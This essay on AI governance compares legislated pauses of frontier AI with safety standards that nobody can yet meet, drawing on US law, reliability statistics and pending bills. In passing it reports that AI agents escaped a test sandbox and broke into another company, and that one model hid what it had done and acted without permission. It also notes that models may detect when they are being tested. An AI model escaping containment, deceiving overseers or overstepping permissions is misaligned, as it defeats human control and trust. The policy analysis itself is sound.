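# Halting frontier AI by open legislation or by a safety standard no one can meet

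## The two routes and why the choice arises for frontier AI

A government that wants to stop work on the most capable AI systems has two broad options. It can pass a law that explicitly forbids the work, or it can require developers to prove that a system is safe before they continue, though no developer yet knows how to prove this. Training stops either way, but the measures differ in who makes the decision, what a reader can learn from the text, what a court will later examine, and what must happen before work can resume. The choice matters most in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, and where acts of Congress and federal agency rules are made through quite different processes.

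Either measure would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet built. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document of May 2026, adopts the definitions in both laws, so at least one large developer already classifies its models this way.

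A legislated pause is a law that explicitly halts some class of AI development, for instance by forbidding any training run above a stated amount of computation for three years. An affirmative safety standard requires a developer to show that its system is safe enough before proceeding. Such a standard forbids nothing outright, and in most industries that have one, companies meet it and carry on. It becomes a de facto halt when nobody can currently meet it. Whether a standard halts development therefore depends on the state of the science as well as on the wording, and the same wording could stop every developer in one year and let several through a few years later.

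The usual way to make this showing is with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Both works define a safety case in terms of deployment, meaning release to users or use on real tasks. A rule meant to halt development has to require the safety case before or during training, when there is less of a system to examine.

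### Statutes and agency rules

For a bill to become a statute, the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text. The President then signs or vetoes it, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. In the Senate, a minority can usually hold up a bill unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate. Statutes are therefore hard to pass and about as hard to repeal. A court can strike down a statute for violating the Constitution, but it does not ordinarily ask Congress to produce the evidence behind the statute or explain why it chose one remedy over another.

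A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so every agency rule must rest on a statute that delegates authority. Congress names a problem, gives some guidance and leaves the detail to the agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule normally publishes a draft, takes written comments from the public, and then issues a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. Lawyers call this notice and comment. Companies that the rule harms can sue. The court will ask whether the statute gave the agency this power, whether the agency followed the procedure, and whether it considered the evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. The last test is called arbitrary-and-capricious review. If the rule fails any of these tests, the court can strike it down, and the agency must then start again or give up.

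A safety standard usually adds a further step. Once the rule is in force, each developer submits its case, the agency approves or refuses it, and the developer can also challenge a refusal in court. A de facto halt of this kind consists of refusals, or of applications that developers never file because they expect to lose, rather than a single order to stop.

The choice between an open pause and a safety standard is not the same as the choice between a statute and an agency rule. Congress could write an unmeetable standard into a statute. It could also pass a conditional moratorium, a ban that lifts when a stated condition is met. Such a law would be openly worded as a pause but would end in much the same way as a halt under a safety standard.

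### The affirmative safety proposal

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety standard for advanced AI might require. A regulator would list categories of risk and set the highest probability it would tolerate for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities, in both training and release, keep each risk below that limit. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's sample table, offered only as an illustration, sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 each for biological weapons made with the help of AI, cyberattacks that threaten national security, and AI systems escaping human control with catastrophic results. The limit for an unexpected economic shock is 1 in 1,000.

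The precedents come from industry. For example, the paper notes that a reactor design in the United States must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this figure because they know how pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to the next. Wasil and colleagues do not specify a time period for their own figures. A regulator would have to, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each model adds up to roughly 1 in 1,000 over a hundred models.

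Testing alone would not show that a model meets such a threshold. If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a *p* as high as 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, that chance must fall below 0.05, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure (roughly 3/*p*). A laboratory can run that many, but the trials have to resemble real use, and Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test environment. The threshold also concerns a catastrophe in the world, while a failed trial is only a bad answer to a prompt, so the developer would need a credible account of how often bad answers lead to catastrophe.

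For this reason the proposal looks beyond a model's outputs to its internal workings and to how its developer trained it. One suggested test starts with two models that behave identically on a set of inputs. One follows instructions, while the other does so only when it infers that an evaluator is watching. The developer has to tell them apart from their internals alone, then do the same with perhaps a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive. The proposal, written in June 2024, acknowledges that the science was far from this. It states that research on the mechanisms inside models had yielded no known finding that meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety, and that few formal guarantees were known for any frontier system. That assessment is now dated, but the test is still a good example of what strong evidence would look like.

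A developer that cannot make its case would have to stop. *Affirmative safety* cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which holds that where catastrophic risks are present, work should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Wasil and colleagues strongly agree, and would like a regulatory body to review the evidence and apply this principle. They present their scheme as risk management, not as a plan to end frontier development, but it plainly allows for a halt.

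### What developers can and cannot show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI typically rest on: inability (the model lacks the dangerous capability), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). By late 2026 all three were in doubt for the most capable models, judging mainly by what OpenAI has published about its own.

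The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is unable to cause serious harm, but this stops being true as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold on its own scale of cyber danger. By then, OpenAI had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

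Arguments that frontier AI can be kept under control became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI hardened its research environments in August, but in September an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The blogger thezvi describes this episode in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

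OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore leans on containment during research. It had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to the *Journal* as quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. It is somewhat reassuring that testing found these faults before release, but showing that a model has no faults is harder than finding one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally and that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so a safety case based on those evaluations would have been wrong.

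Developers offer a set of procedures in place of a strong demonstration. OpenAI layers its safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent, the team has to answer it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans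 to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

These constraints have stopped real work, but the company itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. An internal safety group advises on what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice, with oversight from a board committee. Other developers have made comparable promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared features a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities arrive before the mitigations for them.

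Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much such policies commit developers to. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. This gap is central because a company that has not defined a tolerable level of risk cannot show that it is below that level. They graded documents rather than conduct, and did so before the changes of 2026, but their study is still the broadest evidence that the weakness extends beyond OpenAI.

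### Why the question has become practical

Developers themselves now ask for binding rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called on Congress to set mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Members of Congress had already introduced AI bills in 2025 and 2026. Competition is part of the reason developers want such rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

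On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the industry limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This outlines an affirmative safety standard, whose first test would be whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That test is much less demanding than proving that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. A vote for "proof of safety" leaves open which of the two developers must meet, and a developer might meet the first with no hope of meeting the second.

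OpenAI did not say who would enforce its proposed limits on superintelligence or what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented legislative proposals on the pace of development only hours before. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, said that AI that improves itself without human involvement should wait until it is safe, and that whether to proceed must also depend on "informed democratic choices". Experts may be able to settle whether a system is safe, but a safety standard does not obviously provide for anyone to decide whether a country wants it.

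### The dispute and the terms of comparison

If a regulator adopted thresholds like those in the 2024 proposal and every developer failed to meet them, critics would call the result a ban without a vote. They would argue that elected representatives should decide openly whether to stop a whole industry, and that anyone who knowingly sets an unreachable standard gets a ban while claiming only to have asked for safety. Defenders would see an ordinary burden of proof. They would argue that nobody says the government has banned a medicine when its maker cannot show that it works, and that AI developers are likewise responsible if they cannot show that their systems are safe.

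One weakness in the comparison with medicine is that a drug company knows in advance what kind of trial would satisfy the regulator, while an AI developer currently does not. Defenders of the standard can answer that this ignorance is a reason for caution, and Wasil and colleagues treat a poorly understood system as a source of risk in its own right. Much then depends on whether the regulator would approve a system if a developer presented good evidence. An open pause avoids the charge of concealment, but a ban based on computing power alone would stop even a developer that had solved the safety problem.

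Six considerations bear on a choice between the routes, and they need not all favour the same one.

- Legal authority: whether the body that imposes the halt has the power to do so, and can defend its use of that power in court.
- Honesty: whether the makers of the measure could avow its purpose openly, reasons included, a requirement that philosophers call the publicity condition.
- Accountability: whether voters can tell which of their representatives brought the halt about.
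- Predictability: whether investors and researchers can work out beforehand what they may do and for how long.
- Durability: whether the halt survives lawsuits and changes of government, and ends when the reason for it does.
- Credibility abroad: whether other governments, China's above all, would believe that American developers had stopped and would stay stopped.

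## Telling whether a safety standard amounts to a halt

A safety standard amounts to a halt if no developer can get permission to proceed, however well it does its work. This is rarely clear from the wording of the rule. A requirement to "show that the risk is acceptably low" is routine for a bridge designer but, at present, an unsolved research problem for the developer of a frontier model. A more practical test is to trace how an application would move through the process if it came from a capable, honest developer whose system really is safe. This means asking what the developer would have to submit, whether any method exists for producing it, who would review it, and when they would have to answer. If the application would be approved, the standard is strict but does not halt the work. If it would fail, the point of failure shows what would have to change before work could resume.

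A safety standard can amount to a halt for some activities but not for others. One that stops every training run above 10^26 operations may not affect smaller models or models already released.

### Four ways a standard can stop work

The safe system in this exercise may not exist. If the lowest risk anyone can achieve is 1 in 1,000, a limit of 1 in 100,000 stops every developer, and better documentation will not help. Work resumes only when somebody builds a safer system or the regulator accepts more risk. This is probably the easiest kind of halt to defend, because if the limit is sensible, the work is too dangerous. But somebody has to choose the limit, and a bill that requires "no risk of catastrophe" sets one that no technology meets.

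A rule can also demand evidence that no method can supply, which stops safe and dangerous systems alike. OpenAI wants federal law to cover dangers including loss of human control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that neither has an accepted measurement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for safety guarantees before a developer builds a risky system, partly because a finished model might detect that it is being tested. But a developer has even less evidence to offer before it has trained its model. Sometimes the missing evidence has to come from someone other than the applicant. California, for example, bars new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of high-level waste.

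A safety standard can block every developer because no model can meet its limit or because no one can produce the evidence it requires. The two cases look the same from outside, since nobody gets approval in either. Research that makes models safer helps in the first case. In the second, a developer may already meet the limit but need better measurement to prove it.

A review may never finish if the agency asks for more data after each submission, starts again whenever the developer updates the model, or waits for another office to define a term. Khan gives a cautionary example from cybersecurity. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents were reportable. That delay only postponed a duty, but it would have stopped companies if they had needed approval under the same unsettled definition.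 Delay also hurts AI developers more than most applicants, because developers replace their leading models within months. A frontier model may not be worth selling after a two-year review, whereas a drug still is.

Finally, an agency that has clear criteria and intends to apply them may lack the staff to decide cases. Suppose five developers each file four safety cases a year, and each case occupies two reviewers for a year. An agency with 20 reviewers can finish ten of the 20 cases. After three years it has a backlog of 30, and a new applicant faces a three-year wait. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, could face such a shortage. Khan expects the scarcity of experts, whom developers also want to hire, to limit CAISI more than computing power would. More money can shorten a queue, but it will not fix a procedure that has no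 end. Understaffing is also the least visible way to bring about a halt, since a cut to an agency's budget can stop an industry without any change to the safety standard.

### When the agency does not answer

Delays and understaffing at a reviewing agency stop work only if developers can't proceed without its approval. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a mandate is weakest when the agency is most overloaded. If the law instead made developers wait for the agency's approval, the same backlog would hold up every release.

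A government's power to refuse deployment does not determine whether a safety standard amounts to a halt either. Khan describes the framework Anthropic published eight days after OpenAI's as a testing regime in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. A drafter would still have to specify what a developer may do before the government decides. The American AI Security Act, a current bill, has a clause on what happens when the agency does not respond.

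If the agency's silence counts as refusal, a developer has reason to file a complete case quickly, but officials have little reason to hurry, since the public is more likely to blame them for approving a system that causes a disaster than for delaying an application. If silence counts as permission, a developer gains by sending the agency more documents than it can review in time, and officials who are running out of time may refuse just to prevent automatic approval. Khan suggests a limited extension, instead of automatic permission, when the agency misses its deadline. This helps only if the extension expires and the agency cannot reset the deadline by asking another question.

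### What clean test results can prove

A developer needs about 3/*p* clean trials to rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so *p* is the 95% upper bound.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials.

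A regulator that requires a test run with no failures is in practice demanding a much safer system than its published limit implies. A system exactly at the limit of one failure in 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, as intended. But a system ten times safer still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. A longer test that allows a few failures would fail fewer good systems, but it would cost more to run.

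The calculation also makes several assumptions, all of them doubtful for frontier AI:

- The trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one request do not count as a thousand trials.
- The failure rate stays constant. A malicious user searches for the inputs that cause failure, so the rate in that user's hands may be far higher than in the test.
- The trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to carry it over to another.
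- The tester notices every failure. If a model conceals what it has done, the tester may record a success.
- The system does not change. After a repair, the developer cannot assume that the new version is even as reliable as the old one, since a bad repair can add a worse fault. Strictly, the count of clean trials starts again.

### Why the calculation fits rare catastrophes badly

Even if every assumption held, confirming a very low failure rate by testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for software on which lives depend. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With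 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for some time without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for as long again before its first failure. A thousand hours without failure justify an even bet on the next thousand but provide very little evidence about the next million. Anyone confident of a much longer run must have had other grounds for confidence before watching the program.

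AI developers have one advantage over the aircraft engineers of the 1990s, because they can run many copies of a model at once and complete millions of short trials. But a catastrophe may unfold over months and involve other people, other machines and government responses. Nobody can run the world 300,000 times to check that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs.

Engineers usually estimate the chance of a rare disaster by breaking it into steps, estimating how often each step fails and multiplying those rates. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, all three miss only one in a billion. If the attacks that get past one safeguard tend to get past the others, the combined rate could be as bad as 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested independence directly. Programmers wrote 27 versions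 of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is a serious difficulty for developers like OpenAI that rely on layers of safeguards, because even if the layers work well together, developers can't establish how well by multiplying their separate failure rates.

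A good track record still leaves substantial doubt about whether the next model will be safe. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models that chance is 11/12, so there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but a frontier model is by definition meant to go beyond them.

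Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options: lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up on proving it by experiment. Aviation largely took the second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the certification of aircraft software. In their blunt paraphrase, regulators required a very low probability of failure, accepted that nobody could prove it, and certified the software on other, insufficient evidence. Some colleagues called this paraphrase a caricature.

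So a numerical safety requirement that no one can verify does not necessarily halt a technology. Aircraft flew under such a requirement because regulators accepted careful design, reviews and extensive testing in place of statistical proof. Whether an AI safety standard stops development therefore depends on what the regulator accepts as a substitute. If good practice is enough, the number is only an aspiration and development continues, but it stops if the regulator insists on proof. A bill that sets a limit without specifying the evidence required leaves this choice to officials. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have regulators admit that the proof is missing, and then either refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk as a political decision.

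They also warn against treating the limits of proof as fixed. For example, faster computers had made far longer tests possible since their first paper, although the main worry then became whether the testing equipment could be trusted. Work on measurement alone may make it possible to meet a standard that is impossible to meet today.

### When an impossible standard worked

A technology-forcing standard is a requirement that industry cannot yet meet, set so that it will develop the means to do so. The best-known American example, according to the think tank Equitable Growth (2016), is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the rules for 1970 models allowed. No production car could do this. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings, quotes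 the carmakers' trade association as saying that manufacturers "would be forced to shut down". The shutdown never came, though the project's name suggests that it mainly collects warnings that proved wrong.

Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if a suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had tried in good faith to meet them, the companies had shown that the technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise. The agency had 60 days to decide. Five companies applied in the spring of 1972, and in May the EPA refused them all.

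Four of them sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington decided the case, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, in 1973. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and it had not done so over the 50,000 miles the law required. The agency still predicted that the companies could comply. It based this on emissions at 4,000 miles, multiplied by a factor for wear. For Ford it used factors of about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5 and concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, although it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions.

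The court sent the decision back to the EPA. The companies had the burden of showing that the technology was unavailable, and the court found that they had met it with tests on actual cars. To overcome those results, the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable. The court also reasoned that an unnecessary one-year suspension would add only modestly to pollution, while wrongly refusing one could do grave economic harm.

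An EPA official had argued the reverse, that refusing was the safer mistake because the agency could always relax the limits later. The court replied that relaxing them late would hurt the company that had worked hardest to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead, and cleaner cars at the time drove worse and cost more, so Ford would have had to compete with rivals whose cars had neither drawback. An AI developer that gave up capability to meet a safety standard would have the same complaint if the regulator later excused everyone else.

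In theory the EPA could have shut down the car industry in 1975. The court thought the agency would "undoubtedly never" do so, because about one American job in seven depended on cars, and the bill's sponsor had said that Congress would step in first. But a legislature might well let a safety standard stop new frontier AI training, because that training employs far fewer people and existing models would stay in use.

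On 11 April 1973 the EPA granted the suspension but set interim limits (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). The limits were stricter in California, which had about a tenth of the country's new car sales. They would require every passenger car sold there to have a catalytic converter, a device that cleans the exhaust chemically. Manufacturers could then learn to mass-produce converters before the whole country depended on them.

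| Cars | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limit, national | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Nearly all carmakers fitted converters to some of their models in 1975. Further postponements followed, and in 1977 Congress moved the original limits for the two pollutants to the 1980 and 1981 model years, when an improved converter made them achievable. The industry took about six years longer than the statute first allowed, and kept selling cars throughout. Cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026). Technology forcing does not always work this well. Airbags became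 standard only in the 1990s, though the federal government first proposed requiring them in 1969.

### A path, a date and a willing regulator

The car limits were demanding but not a halt, partly because the companies had a plausible path to compliance. They knew they would be measured in grams per mile on a prescribed test, and they had a device that already worked in prototypes. Success was uncertain, but engineers could say what remained to be done. A developer that must show its model will not deceive its overseers has no comparable test. It has a path only if researchers can name the next steps and show progress on them, for instance by detecting deliberately planted deception more reliably each year.

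A date also matters. Without one, a halt can continue simply because nobody has to reconsider it. The Clean Air Act gave carmakers until 1975 and specified when they could ask for more time, so officials had to defend each decision in public. It also matters whether companies can keep operating while they work on compliance. Carmakers kept selling cars, but developers under an affirmative safety standard would have to stop until they had their proof. They could still study existing models, but they would have less revenue to pay for the research and could not test their methods on the more capable systems the standard is meant to govern.

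The regulator must also be willing to approve products that meet its standard. The EPA plainly wanted cleaner cars to reach the market. It demanded data from carmakers and catalyst suppliers. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the agency needed its own picture of what was feasible because an antitrust settlement had barred the companies from sharing their research on emissions. The EPA also removed an obstacle that no carmaker could remove alone, which was that lead in petrol ruins catalysts. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts that from 1974 the agency introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

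If an agency has never approved anything, its willingness to do so is harder to judge, because perhaps no applicant deserved approval. The Food and Drug Administration's mass refusals of vaping products have led to this argument. The reasons an agency gives are better evidence than its approval rate. If the agency tells each applicant it refuses what would have been enough, and keeps to that answer when the applicant returns, the standard is probably genuine. If it changes the requirements whenever an applicant comes close to meeting them, the standard amounts to a halt.

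On these criteria, a rule requiring statistical proof that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000 would halt frontier development today, because there is no known way to meet it and no reason to expect one by a given date. A rule requiring developers to show that they can reliably monitor their models, the first threshold OpenAI has proposed, looks more like the car limits, provided that someone defines "reliably". Most realistic bills would fall between the two, setting a limit that sounds strict but leaving the agency a good deal of discretion over what evidence to accept. Legislators who want a demanding standard and not a halt can narrow that discretion by requiring the agency to publish, by a fixed date, examples of evidence it would accept. If the agency cannot produce any, legislators will know that their standard amounts to a halt.

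## Reading the current US bills and orders: what each would stop and how

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least eight measures that could stop some part of frontier AI development, and Congress had enacted none of them. The measures' titles don't reliably show what they would do. One bill with "ban" in its name includes a pause that officials could end once they had written some rules. Another bill, about safety testing, could block every new release if its regulator never answered. Comparing the measures requires knowing which activity each would stop, who would decide, what would happen if the responsible officials did nothing, and how the stop would end.

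### Bills that openly stop work

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, broadly meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most kinds of thinking, and temporarily pause "advanced" AI. The House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year.

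During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through extra training) a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Models already on the market could stay there. But unless the final text makes an exception for repairs, a developer that found a dangerous fault in a released model could not retrain it to remove the fault.

The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, so it would continue indefinitely if officials did nothing. The President would control much of the timing, since he nominates the secretary who would hire the staff and write the rules. Members of Congress would vote on the bill without knowing how long the pause would last, because an administration could shorten it by rushing out lenient rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

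A safety standard would then replace the pause. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If the department's rules demanded proof that no developer could give, they would still block frontier releases after the pause formally ended.

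The scope of the permanent ban is harder to determine. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to The Standard, the House bill sets a higher bar, requiring that the system surpass human abilities across most fields. Frontier models already match people on many tasks, so a prosecutor might argue that models already on sale count as superintelligence under the summary's wording.

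The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some current models, such as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, may well meet that description. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, so developers would have good reason to avoid any system that might be covered. Only a new act of Congress could lift this ban.

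Sanders had already proposed a halt to data center construction, which is further up the supply chain. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), his bill S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law, including projects already under way. It covers sites of more than 20 megawatts with high-powered server racks or liquid cooling, as well as any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its power capacity. Developers could keep training models in existing data centers, so the bill would slow frontier development as computing power ran short, but would not stop it at once.

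Only Congress could lift this moratorium. The Secretary of Energy would collect information and publish quarterly reports, but construction could not resume until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The conditions go well beyond safety. For example, new data centers must not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and the country must share in the wealth that AI companies generate. A later Congress could ignore the list, because an ordinary statute can repeal an earlier one. The conditions would still matter politically, since anyone proposing a simple repeal would have to explain why they no longer applied.

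One condition for ending the pause in S. 4214 is that the federal government must review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they are "safe and effective". The bill therefore uses an open pause to press Congress into adopting a safety standard. Representative Ro Khanna of California reportedly plans a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

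### Bills that require testing or approval

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with the draft SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in force.

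A licensing rule like MONITOR's stops release but not training. A developer could build a more capable model and, unless another provision prevented it, use that model internally while waiting for a decision. If the regulator doesn't decide, the model stays unreleased unless the law specifies otherwise, so a backlog alone could stop new releases.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of AI models.) The House draft reportedly includes a power to limit growth in capabilities. This would differ from both a ban and a licence, because a developer whose model passed every available safety test could still have to wait if the model was too large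 an advance on earlier ones. The regulator would need a measure of capability and a permitted rate of increase. By setting that rate at zero, it could pause frontier development by administrative decision, even if the law never mentioned a pause.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a different kind of limit, one on speed. His outline of 30 November includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An advantage of a fixed wait is that it ends on a known date even if officials do nothing. The outline also includes risk assessments before training and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing, which could delay it for much longer. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied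 that "Laws are better" than blog posts and again called for a ban.

The American AI Security Act, like OpenAI's blueprint, lets a developer release its model if the reviewers miss their deadline. The rule protects developers from delay but does not settle how demanding a review should be when it finishes on time.

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would fine developers who fail to comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior" (Congress Docket).

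S. 2938 requires developers to submit to testing but does not set a safety level they must meet. A company that cooperated and got alarming results would still be in compliance. The bill is therefore a weaker barrier than MONITOR, though its test results could give Congress evidence for a stricter law.
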